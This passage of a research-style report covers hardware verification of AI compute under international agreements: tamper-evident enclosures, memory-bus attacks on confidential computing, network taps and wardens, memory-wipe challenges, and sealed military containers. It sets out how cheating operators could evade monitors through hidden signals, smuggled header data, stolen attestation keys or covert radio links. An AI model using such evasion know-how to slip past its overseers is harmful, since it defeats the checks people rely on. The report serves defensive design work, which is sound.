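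A gentler method is to encrypt the chip's firmware with the PUF key, so that a chip in a broken casing cannot start. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated owner, who needs only one leaked copy of the firmware to unlock every chip.

With so many enclosures, false alarms become a serious problem. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in a hundred years, the imaginary site would still have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. An inspection after each alarm would be a nuisance, but if each alarm destroyed the chip, the owner would lose about 1,000 working chips a year without having done anything wrong.

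### Getting the heat out

People have long known how to seal small devices, but most sealed devices don't run as hot as an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. That would warm a one-kilogram block of copper by about 3°C every second, so the heat has to pass out through the security boundary as fast as the chip produces it.

The boundary can run between the chip and its cooler. The protective layer must then be very thin and conduct heat very well, while still containing whatever detects a break-in. The other option is to enclose the cooler too, but then something has to carry the heat out through the casing.

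With air cooling, the casing needs large openings. If the air warms by 10°C as it passes through, removing 1,200 watts takes about 6,000 liters of air per minute. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensing could record the exact shape of the foam and detect any damage to it.

Water carries far more heat than air in the same volume. With the same 10°C rise, a narrow pipe carrying about 1.7 liters per minute would be enough. The pipe could pass through the wall with a porous barrier inside it. Or the water inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a separate outer loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. The closed loop looks like the most secure option, but it puts more plumbing inside a box that nobody is supposed to open, and a leak or blockage could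 leave the owner without a working chip.

Space is also tight. Nvidia's 72-chip rack needs liquid cooling because its chips are packed closely together to keep the cables short and fast. A casing around each chip or board has to fit into this layout without blocking a connector, and a new chip generation may need a new casing. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because racks and trays come in standard sizes.

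### How well chips and casings resist attack

The best evidence that a small casing can keep people out comes from security modules, the devices that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. A US government standard, FIPS 140, rates their physical defenses, with level 4 the highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

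This record is encouraging but limited. The makers reveal little about their defenses, so few outsiders can judge them. A government that broke one would also be unlikely to announce it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

An owner who wants 1,000 unmonitored chips would have to break into 1,000 casings without leaving a mark. If inspectors can recognize a tampered casing and check 300 of the site's 100,000 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. Small enclosures work best against this kind of attack, and much less well against one that works on every device once somebody has discovered it.

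*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two more ways around the casing. An attacker could compromise manufacturing so that the devices are defective from the start, or divert finished devices to a secret data center and tamper with them there without worrying about inspectors.

Chip makers promise much less than the makers of security modules. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia aims to stop only "basic physical attacks", such as a device on the wiring that copies data. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern chip package to reach its wiring is technically hard and likely to destroy the chip. This gives the GPU some protection, but its confidential computing depends on the CPU next to it, whose memory is much easier to reach.

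In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on that memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, used a device between the CPU and an older type of memory to defeat the protection on Intel processors (Intel, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that a similar attack works on the current type, DDR5, and on recent server processors from both Intel and AMD. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

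The attack let them extract the keys behind Intel's attestation from a fully updated machine. With such a key, they could sign false reports about any computer. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and run GPU work without any protection. The GPU's attestation of its own condition was accurate, but nothing reliably tied the GPU to the computer that was supposed to contain it, so they did not have to break the GPU.

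Neither CPU maker plans to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company will offer no mitigation because its design does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says that Intel's design does not cover them. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that no software update can change how existing processors encrypt their memory. They recommend accepting only processors in places known to be physically secure.

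Attackers don't always need physical access either, and no casing of any size can prevent an attack that uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack, which extracted the root secret behind attestation on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors.

| Attack | Would a casing around the GPU stop it? | Would a casing around the whole server stop it? |
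|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | No, the CPU's memory is outside | Only while the casing holds, and if the verifier rejects keys from unsealed machines |
| TEE.fail | No, for the same reason | On the same conditions |
| Root secret of AMD's Milan | No | No |

The condition about unsealed machines matters because a thief can take a key from any vulnerable processor, including one at home. The verifier therefore needs a list of the particular processors it has sealed. These attacks also count against single-chip enclosures that rely on today's confidential computing, because such enclosures depend partly on components outside them. A board-sized casing that also encloses the CPU and its memory would be better, as would a flexHEG design in which the guarantee processor produces the evidence without involving the CPU.

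Baker and colleagues call the wider record of security features in fast chips mixed at best. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. They also see some improvement elsewhere, since publicly known methods for breaking iPhone protections now work only on phones with long-outdated software. Security experts they interviewed wanted chips to have a separate region used only for security, which Baker and colleagues say Nvidia's chips lack. That criticism may be too harsh, because Gu and colleagues found a small processor on the H100 that Nvidia designed specifically for confidential computing, but Nvidia has published too little about the processor for outsiders to judge.

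The existing features may be good enough for a national regulator. Petrie and Aarne note that a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. A regulator in the United States can also presumably trust Nvidia. But Petrie and Aarne do not expect the same features to withstand a state that has the chips in its own buildings.

### Whether rivals can trust the same processor

The verifier needs to know that the owner cannot make the guarantee processor issue false reports, and the owner needs to know that the processor isn't leaking secrets. Each may suspect the other of tampering with the processor's design or manufacture.

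Petrie and Aarne think the parties can settle these doubts if the processor is small enough. A guarantee processor can be slower and simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can publish the full design, which AI chip makers keep secret. Experts from both sides could study the design, then pick finished chips at random, scan them and check them against the published design. The parties could also use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure makes irregularities easier to find, and a saboteur in the factory cannot know what each part of the chip will later be used for. Another option is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in the casing and accept an answer only if at least two of them agree.

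The software may be easier to verify than the chip. In *flexHEG*, Davidad says that HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can create software with no exploitable bugs. They do this through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. But such a proof doesn't cover the silicon the program runs on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly suggests that firmware, software and the logical design are the parts best suited to checking after the fact, which leaves the finished chip as the hard part to check.

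Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that the field largely stop trying to build general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya's main objection is that the silicon itself is hard to check. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only its dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout as it was, so the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Even a flawless guarantee processor would not be enough, because the parts that convert light from a fiber into data contain complicated processors of their own.

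Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* says that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust. The later working paper says they did succeed with extremely minimal chips.

Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own processors, which check each other. Both sides need to trust only simple parts without any logic, such as optical splitters. One splitter lets the prover confirm that the verifier's device sends out only fingerprints. The device could still hide a message in the signal's timing or the color of its light, so the prover's equipment receives the signal and retransmits it. A second splitter then returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which confirms that the prover hasn't changed the contents.

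If the sides disagree, they investigate. A rigged device could still leak one bit with each deliberate error, so the parties would agree in advance on how many errors to tolerate.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Using three guarantee processors that vote also avoids having to trust any one of them. And if arms control researchers managed to build very simple trusted chips, a guarantee processor that only counted operations and signed logs might be feasible. But flexHEG also involves encrypting NVLink traffic, which takes very fast hardware, and repeating part of a Blackwell chip's work, which takes a lot of computing power. Scher and Thiergart find little precedent for a fast processor that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne have a good case if the parties can keep the processor's job small, but Cankaya's doubts seem stronger for anything like their full design.

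Cross-checking requires each state to be able to make its own trusted processors, which Cankaya concedes takes years for some components. The scheme also relies on continuous guarding with cameras, sensors or vetted staff, because Cankaya doubts that seals and PUFs alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. Most importantly, two sets of processors, several splitters and a guard make sense at the edge of a pod or a building, but not around each of 100,000 chips. A state that accepts Cankaya's argument will therefore tend to choose a larger boundary.

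Baker and colleagues don't rely on either answer alone. They treat the features inside AI chips as one of six layers of verification, and count flexHEG under another because its guarantee processor is separate from the chip. Only the chip's own features have direct access to the code and data, while every outside method has to infer what the chip did from its traffic or power use. But the same chip then does the work and provides the evidence of what it did, so any improvement in security may delay or slow down a product that its maker wants to sell. Baker and colleagues think that without a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips, these features will probably have flaws that nobody can repair.

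Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a cheater has a 30 percent chance of getting past the chip's own checks and the same chance of getting past a network tap. If the two fail independently, the chance of getting past both is 9 percent. If the same supplier made the critical parts of both, a single planted flaw could defeat them together, and the chance could be as high as 30 percent.

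## Enclosing a server, a rack or a pod

Duplicate processors and fiber splitters become practical at the edge of a pod. Harack and colleagues see the pod as a natural unit because it usually contains a complete operation, such as one exchange with a user, and needs only a few outside links. A gateway, a specialized machine through which all outside traffic must pass, could record that traffic for the verifier.

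The same reasoning applies to licensing schemes, in which hardware runs at full speed only while it has a valid permit. Important models generally need more than one chip, so Harack and colleagues consider the pod the better unit to license. At the imaginary site, that would mean 1,389 permits instead of 100,000.

### Rack-sized computers in 2026

Manufacturers partly determine how large a pod is. Harack and colleagues suggest that developers may organize their work around the machines on sale. Nvidia has kept 72 chips per rack in its latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72. The links between those chips carry 260 terabytes per second in total, twice as much as in the previous generation, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. A boundary around the rack keeps all of this traffic inside. A rack can also have more than enough memory for a complete model. AMD's competing Helios rack has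 31 terabytes, enough for about 38 copies of Llama 3.1 405B.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts the data on every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, and describes the racks as cryptographically attested, so that a customer can check their state before handing over any data. The encryption helps protect against an intruder who probes the cables inside the rack. But as with single chips, a rival state that distrusts Nvidia has little reason to trust the attestation. VentureBeat also says the benefits depend on attestation working in practice, and cites a survey in which 84 percent of organizations reported difficulties validating it.

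Encryption can also prevent the verifier from reading recorded traffic. Cankaya notes that an operator can normally hand over the keys once a session has ended, but not if the keys never leave the protected hardware. In that case, the parties would have to agree that the rack either sends its traffic through the tap unencrypted or releases old keys for audits.

VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's approach with AMD's, which prioritizes open standards for the connections between chips. Open standards might help a verifier, because an outside company could more easily build a tap for an open connection than for Nvidia's proprietary NVLink.

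### One request through a tapped pod

When someone asks a chatbot on one of the site's racks to summarize a contract, the tap fingerprints the request and the answer along with everything else on the frontend link. The prover keeps the plain data and a list of what each fingerprint covers. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the tap computes these fingerprints, or hashes, over groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It sends them over a fiber to both the verifier and the prover, who each record the hashes' arrival time. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message.

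The hashes don't start and end where the answers do. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a tap that hashes 150 packets at a time while the rack sends two answers of 120 and 70 tokens, one token per packet. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with token 31 of the second answer.

Months later, the verifier might pick the first of these hashes at random. The prover then has to give the audit computers both requests, both answers and the conditions under which the rack produced them. The conditions matter because computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, which can occasionally change a word in the answer. The audit computers therefore need to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among the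 chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and a single integer can record it.

If the prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer leads to an investigation. If the audit computers disagree with one another, they release no result, and this also leads to an investigation.

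The prover has to store a lot of data for this, but can afford to. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each of 100,000 Hopper chips produces 2,000 tokens per second, and that the software wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing a year of output would take 1,260 petabytes of disk space and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. For one rack of 72 chips, that is about 0.9 petabytes, or 32 large hard drives costing roughly €16,000. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, with no compression and a separate packet for every token.

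Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of a gateway that hashes whole files and messages instead of groups of packets. The verifier could then request a particular kind of record, such as a chatbot answer, without also receiving part of another. But the gateway would need more complicated software to interpret the traffic, which would give an attacker more to exploit. In *A system overview*, the tap stays simple and the prover labels the records instead. This looks like the better choice when the prover and verifier are rivals, because the audit computers can check the labels later.

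### How rivals can check the same tap

As in the earlier designs, a splitter on the outgoing fiber lets the prover compare the tap's hashes with its own and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. They can also swap it for a spare at any time and take the original to a laboratory.

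It is harder to stop the prover from smuggling data past the tap, because every packet has a header, a kind of address label, with fields that the sender's software can fill in almost freely. A dishonest operator could use these fields to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add an active warden, a device that overwrites them with random numbers. But whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together:

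1. The prover's device and the verifier's device each pick a number and send the other side its hash.
2. Both devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's against the hash.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit into a new one. Neither side knew the other's number when it committed to its own, so neither can control the result.
4. Both sides watch the warden's output through splitters and confirm that it uses the agreed number.

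The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so the packets don't have to wait for them. But the warden holds packets briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message. Users would hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

Even correct hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. If every hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could compute the hashes of all the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in advance, then look up each hash to read the answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could try enough combinations in a month to recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each packet. Hashing 100 packets together would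 also solve the problem.

### What taps have achieved so far

The simulation of this device ran about 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data center, but a pod needs much less bandwidth than such a link provides. Cankaya estimates that 256 Hopper chips running DeepSeek's models produce 385,000 tokens per second, or about 0.77 gigabits per second with formatting. At the same rate per chip, 72 chips would produce about 0.22 gigabits per second, less than six times what the simulation handled. An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could carry the traffic of all 256 chips using less than 10 percent of its capacity.

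Several of the parts already run on real hardware. *A system overview* cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, where 60 devices tap and timestamp the traffic, and researchers at Rice University who turned a programmable network switch into an active warden called NetWarden. Cankaya and colleagues say such wardens can handle 100 gigabits per second. However, NetWarden had to satisfy only one owner. Nobody had built a warden with its functions hardwired into an FPGA, which would leave less software to attack.

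Researchers have also made progress on exact reruns. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in software. In April 2026 DeepSeek published programs for its much larger V4 model that give identical results regardless of how many requests the chips process together. The remaining work is to put the parts together and let hostile experts attack them. Cankaya and colleagues think that one server, one tap and one checking computer would be enough for a first demonstration, and that a small team could build the device in a few months.

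### Memory challenges

A tap records what enters and leaves a pod, but not what is already there. An unapproved model could have been stored on a disk before the tap was installed, and could run whenever the hardware was idle. Memory challenges, which are timed questions about the contents of a machine's memory, could help rule this out.

The verifier can check the pod's memory in two ways. It can request random pieces of the declared model to confirm that the model is in memory. It can also have the machine fill its entire memory with meaningless data, then request random pieces of that data. If the machine returns every piece in time, it has no room left for a hidden model. From then on, anything the pod holds must have come in through the tap or been computed inside.

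samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments with this kind of wipe at the engineering firm Amodo. The verifier sends a short starting value, from which the machine computes a huge number of labels, each of them a hash of earlier ones. It fills its memory with these labels and must then return the ones the verifier asks for within a time limit, which the team set at one millisecond. A cheater who had deleted some labels to make room would have to recompute them. In one millisecond, the team's CPU can compute about 40,900 hashes, but the method ensures that replacing a missing label takes at least 65,536.

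The team first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk. On a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the basic method would have needed about 61 hours for 130 gibibytes, because the machine had to compute some 2,000 labels for every one it kept. Dividing the memory into small chunks made this far quicker. samdorey estimates from these tests that one tray of Nvidia's GB200 rack, a Blackwell system, would take 43 minutes, excluding the questions afterward and the disks, which are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about 95 minutes, so a tray with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours.

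This difference could decide whether regular wipes are practical. A weekly 43-minute wipe would use 0.4 percent of the machines' time, the same as losing about 430 of the imaginary site's 100,000 chips. A weekly 24-hour wipe would use 14 percent, the same as losing about 14,300 chips. Operators could keep the disks outside the trays, as samdorey suggests exploring, but if they also moved the disks out of the pod, every stored file would have to cross the pod's boundary.

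All the memory that the machines can reach has to be wiped at the same time. Otherwise, one tray could copy hidden data to a neighboring tray and retrieve it after the wipe. In principle, a tighter time limit on memory reads could expose this. *A system overview* estimates that a machine needs 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory, and that fetching data from another server adds one to two microseconds. With careful engineering, that added delay would be about ten times the random variation in the network. But nobody has demonstrated such a test between servers, and samdorey's limit of one millisecond leaves far more time than a machine would need to fetch data from a neighbor. For now, the smallest sensible unit to wipe is therefore the whole rack, or several racks if fast links join them.

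A little memory always goes unwiped because it holds the program that does the wiping. Samdorey hopes to get the unwiped total below one gibibyte. One gibibyte could still hold a model with about half a billion weights, but not one the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Fixed sets and encrypted groups

A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another. This limit prevents an operator from combining thousands of chips for a very large training run. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to create a fixed set. The chips can enforce the limit, as researchers at the RAND Corporation have proposed, or the operator can give a pod of a few dozen chips a single, slow network connection to the outside.

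The slow connection would work with existing hardware, but anyone with a spare cable could bypass it, so the verifier has to monitor the wiring constantly. Harack and colleagues adopt Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second, which would make training about 100 times as difficult even after likely improvements in training methods. At that speed, the operator would have to format the answers outside the pod, because the streaming format that Cankaya uses for his estimates expands a token from 17 bits to about 2,000.

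Encryption can create a fixed set that doesn't depend on the cables. The session keys that Petrie and Aarne propose for groups of sealed chips also work for larger enclosures, if each has a guarantee processor that controls its outside links. Suppose racks A and B may work together, but rack C may not join them. A and B send each other their session keys, and C receives neither, so a secret cable from A to C would be useless. When an outside authority approves the group, it can also limit how fast or how long the racks exchange data, and each rack can check the other's approval before it accepts any. The protocol can also work without an authority if every enclosure has a table of the others' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the manufacturing publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. Some network switches save time by adding up the chips'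 results on the way. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors and session keys too.

An encrypted group is harder to extend than a wired one, but its failures are harder to notice. An inspector can see an extra cable, but a stolen key leaves no visible sign. If a pod had both a slow connection and encryption, a cheater would have to defeat two different protections.

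Keys can also hold back a finished model until the verifier has checked it. In a scheme from Harack and colleagues, the enclosure encrypts a newly trained model with one key from the prover and one from the verifier, so that neither can read it alone. The model goes to a neutral data center for testing, and the verifier releases its key only if the model passes. The prover would have a strong incentive to cooperate because it would already have paid for the training. However, the enclosure has to distinguish models from ordinary answers, which must leave without the verifier's encryption.

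Harack and colleagues also consider rules on chip density, or how many chips an operator may keep in one area. These could force operators to spread out their chips, which would make very large training runs harder. But developers are getting better at training across distant sites, which weakens this effect and might lead governments to prefer a few large sites that they can watch closely.

Density rules would also be hard to apply in practice. Companies cluster their data centers in places such as Northern Virginia, where power and internet connections are plentiful. Checking density there would require the chips' precise locations, which armed forces would not want to reveal for their own chips. Fixed sets seem more useful because they limit which chips can work together, wherever those chips are.

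### What a pod boundary misses

A pod can do a lot of computation without sending anything out, and more with each generation of chips. VentureBeat gives the top speed of a Vera Rubin rack as 3.6×10^18 operations per second, for inference with very low-precision numbers. Training would be slower, but even at a tenth of that speed, one rack would perform 10^24 operations in about a month and 10^26 in less than nine years. The 72 H100s in the earlier calculation would need 110 years to perform 10^26. A verifier who relies on a pod being too small to train a large model would have to lower the maximum size regularly.

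A tap on the frontend link also misses models that arrive over a separate storage network. Cankaya thinks hashing all storage traffic is feasible, at about 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's cost, though the cheapest methods depend on optical splitters that engineers still have to test at these speeds.

Some hidden data can pass through the tap inside legitimate answers. If reruns are not exact, the verifier has to accept small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a rack could leak about 14 kilobits per second. One rack would need almost 18 years to leak a one-terabyte model this way, but all 1,389 racks, each sending a different part, could finish in less than five days. This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer and all the racks run at full capacity.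 Even so, a leak too small to matter at one pod can matter a great deal across the site, which makes exact reruns much more valuable.

Computations that use outside tools are harder to verify. Harack and colleagues say that their scheme is not enough to verify computations that use the internet, because a model could then bring in hidden data or send it out in ways that may be impossible to check. Rerunning the model isn't a reliable check either, because a web page may have changed by the time of the audit. The tap therefore provides good evidence for a chatbot that answers only from its own weights, but considerably weaker evidence for an AI agent that searches the web and runs programs on other machines.

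Neighboring racks can also exchange signals that never touch the monitored cables, for example by radio, by sound or through the power supply. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware. This would weaken some signals but not stop them all. A hidden transmitter sending one kilobit per second would need about 200 years to send one 810-gigabyte gradient, far too slow to join two racks in ordinary large-scale training. But it could carry almost 60 tokens of text per second, enough for hidden requests and answers. Stronger protection against such signals involves the whole building.

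### Tray, rack or several racks

In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each tray holds four AI chips. A boundary around the tray gives the verifier more detailed evidence, but it cuts through the NVLink connections, which carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each Vera Rubin chip. Cankaya points out that simple optical splitters won't work on these connections because they run over copper inside the rack. Either the manufacturer would have to change its switches to copy some of the traffic, or another company would have to insert a device into each connection, adding at least about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects both options to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach production. A tray boundary makes more sense if the verifier trusts NVLink's built-in encryption and doesn't need to see the traffic.

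A boundary around several racks is useful when a model runs on more chips than one rack holds. DeepSeek, for instance, has used groups of 18 servers with eight chips each, or 144 chips, to generate answers. If each rack had its own boundary, the racks would have to exchange data across those boundaries to work together. But a larger pod can also do more hidden work.

| | Tray | Rack | Pod of four racks |
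|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 4 | 72 | 288 |
| Enclosures at the imaginary site | 25,000 | 1,389 | 348 |
| Traffic to monitor | NVLink and all other links | Frontend, storage and any links to other racks | Frontend, storage and any links to other pods |
| Can existing equipment tap it? | Not NVLink | Yes for the frontend; probably for storage | Yes for the frontend; probably for storage |
| Memory wipes | Unreliable, because other trays can hold the data | All trays at once | All four racks at once |
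| Time for 10^24 hidden operations (Vera Rubin at a tenth of top speed) | About 19 months | About a month | About 8 days |

The rack is the best starting point for most models in use today, because its edge is where traffic becomes both light enough to record and meaningful enough to check. The operator can combine racks where a model needs them, but the limit should be a number of chips rather than whatever the manufacturer calls a "pod". Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire training run for a leading model could take place inside one without any of its traffic crossing a tap at the pod's edge.

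## Enclosing a movable container whose location stays secret

Inspectors can visit a rack in a commercial data center, but armed forces and intelligence services may refuse to reveal where their computers are, because an enemy could then attack them. They might still accept checks on what the computers do. For such owners, Harack and colleagues propose a containerized data center, a standard shipping container that holds one or more pods. The verifier would know which machines are inside and could check how the owner uses them without knowing where they are.

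The proposal is highly speculative, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge, and there is no sign that anyone has built such a container. But armed forces are starting to use similar hardware without any verification. *Palantir's new battlefield AI containers carrying Nvidia accelerators* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes containers that the software company Palantir has designed for combat zones. *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that two companies are developing AI data centers that the US military could bury quickly.

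A secret container makes sense only for hardware that would be in danger if an enemy could find it. Some computing on military land doesn't need to be hidden. In November 2026, the US Army offered land at nine named bases for commercial data centers (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A verifier could treat those sites like other large data centers if the army let inspectors onto its bases.

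### From the first inspection to the recall

Harack and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The owner brings the container to a facility that both sides have checked. Inspectors from both sides establish which machines it holds and how they are connected.
2. They seal the container and install tamper sensors. The container as a whole can have its own secret key, and so can its chips, pods, network switches and sensors. A cheater would have to copy several keys without setting off an alarm.
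3. Monitoring starts before the container leaves. Devices on its links fingerprint the traffic, as at the edge of a pod, and the sensors begin to report.
4. The owner moves the container to any location it likes.
5. The fingerprints and sensor reports reach the verifier through the owner's network, which hides where they came from.
6. If the verifier loses contact for longer than an agreed time, the owner has to bring the container back for inspection.

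The owner's network also has to hide how long each reply takes, because a quick reply would show that the container was nearby. The owner could hold every reply until half a second had passed, a delay consistent with any location on Earth. But memory challenges with a one-millisecond limit would then not work from a distance, so the verifier would need a trusted timer inside the container.

The time limit on lost contact is hard to set. If it is short, a damaged cable or a hostile verifier who cuts the connection on purpose could force the owner to bring the container back to a known place. A long limit gives the owner time to open the container and tamper with it. Connections are also most likely to fail in combat, when the owner would be least willing to give up the container for an inspection.

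The verifier could also try to follow the container by satellite when it leaves the facility. But Harack and colleagues chose a standard shipping container partly because it is common, and the owner could try to evade tracking in a busy port. The container's power use might not reveal it. Its 288 chips would draw about 350 kilowatts if they were Nvidia B200s, not counting the other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a steady load of one megawatt resembles that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. The generator and the heat would be harder to hide in an empty field.

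Secret locations can also help a cheater. If the verifier found a container of AI chips, it could not tell whether the container was a declared one or an illegal extra. The owner could settle the question only by revealing where one of its declared containers was.

### Why both sides have to inspect together

Some tests require large and complicated equipment, so one side might want to take the container to its own laboratory. If the verifier does this, the owner may fear that the container comes back with a tracking beacon inside. If the owner then searches it in private, the verifier may fear that the owner has swapped some of the chips. Repeating these inspections doesn't help, because whoever had the container last could have changed it.

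Harack and colleagues therefore propose a hardware verification facility, a secure building where engineers from both sides work on the container at the same time and can close it together. Neither side is ever alone with it. The two sides could also use the facility to check network taps and other recording devices that both have to trust.

Taking turns can work if the tests are quick and cheap and would reveal any tampering by the other side. Harack and colleagues suggest that a random number generator based on radioactive decay could set the order of the tests, with no fixed end. Neither side would know which turn was its last, so a later test could still reveal any tampering. This might suit a simple recording device, but a container with hundreds of chips would probably take too long to test repeatedly.

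Even a joint facility cannot rule out hidden modifications inside a finished chip. The owner also faces this risk, because a foreign-made part could contain a transmitter. Baker and colleagues note that blocking radio waves may require a large Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal. A steel container is already close to one, but its openings for cables and cooling would need shielding.

### Sensor readings that give away the location

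The tamper sensors might record vibration, sound or radio waves, and the timing of these readings could reveal where the container is. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier that causes a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse at a known place and then looks for it in the readings. The delay shows how far away the container is, which puts it on a circle around the source. Two more events in other places would narrow the location to a single point. A natural earthquake might work just as well.

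The owner could shield the container against sound and radio waves, or use sensors that record time less precisely, though such sensors may miss a careful intruder. Imprecise timing protects much better against pulses than against earthquakes. A pulse travels 300,000 kilometers in a second, so readings accurate only to the second would be useless for estimating distance. Earthquake waves travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometers per second, so the same readings could give the distance to within about 6 kilometers. With readings accurate only to the minute, the uncertainty would grow to about 360 kilometers.

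Another remedy is to keep the raw readings from the verifier and have secured computers analyze them, reporting only whether they show tampering. The owner could examine the analysis program beforehand to make sure it doesn't calculate the location. This looks like the best remedy because the sensors can remain precise, but both sides have to trust the computers. Harack and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to be perfect, but they think the measures might satisfy the owner enough for a deal.

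### Parts that fail in the field

The owner cannot open the container to replace a broken part, and must either do without the part or bring the container back, which takes time and requires another inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest installing spare capacity and using software that keeps working as parts fail.

Microsoft tried something similar under the sea. From 2018 to 2020, its Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder, about as long as a large shipping container, off the Scottish islands of Orkney (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Less than 1 percent of the servers failed, and the remaining ones took over their work. Microsoft attributed the low failure rate to the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people who might bump into something or pull out a cable.

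This is encouraging, but the cylinder contained no GPUs, drew only 240 kilowatts, and had the sea to cool it. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024, and many observers suggested that sealed hardware was too difficult to repair and upgrade. A container would have the same problem, since new generations of GPUs appear every 12 to 18 months.

Spare capacity should work reasonably well for inference. If each of the four racks holds a complete model, the other three can keep running when one stops. Large training runs are more vulnerable because so many chips and connections have to work together. Technicians often have to unplug and reconnect parts or clean optical fibers by hand. Teague and colleagues think a state could replace much of this work with spare chips and connections, but only at great cost and with long delays.

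### Owners who refuse to provide detailed evidence

Fingerprints of the container's traffic are of little use unless the owner later gives the audit computers the underlying requests and answers. For an army, those records might include targets or battle plans. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether armed forces would ever agree to hand them over, even if only secured computers in a neutral facility processed the data. They suggest that less detailed information, such as totals, could still be useful.

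Traffic totals could help verify an inference-only rule. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a 72-chip rack implies that four such racks need about 5.6 megabytes per second for requests and answers. Much heavier traffic could be a sign that the container was training a model jointly with other containers. But totals cannot show which model is running, so they are not enough to verify a rule that permits only approved or tested models.

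The verifier could also recall some containers for physical inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of sealed monitoring devices, and the same approach could work for whole containers. Suppose an owner has spread 100,000 chips over 348 containers and tampered with 35 of the containers. If the verifier recalls 30 containers at random, it has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that was tampered with. The inspectors would still have to recognize the tampering, and all 30 containers would have to leave their secret locations.

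### Monitoring a closed container by radio

The verifier must also know that nobody has opened the container, preferably without relying on sensors the owner could manipulate. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested a way to do this with radio waves. They developed it mainly for nuclear warheads in storage but also mention data centers as a possible use.

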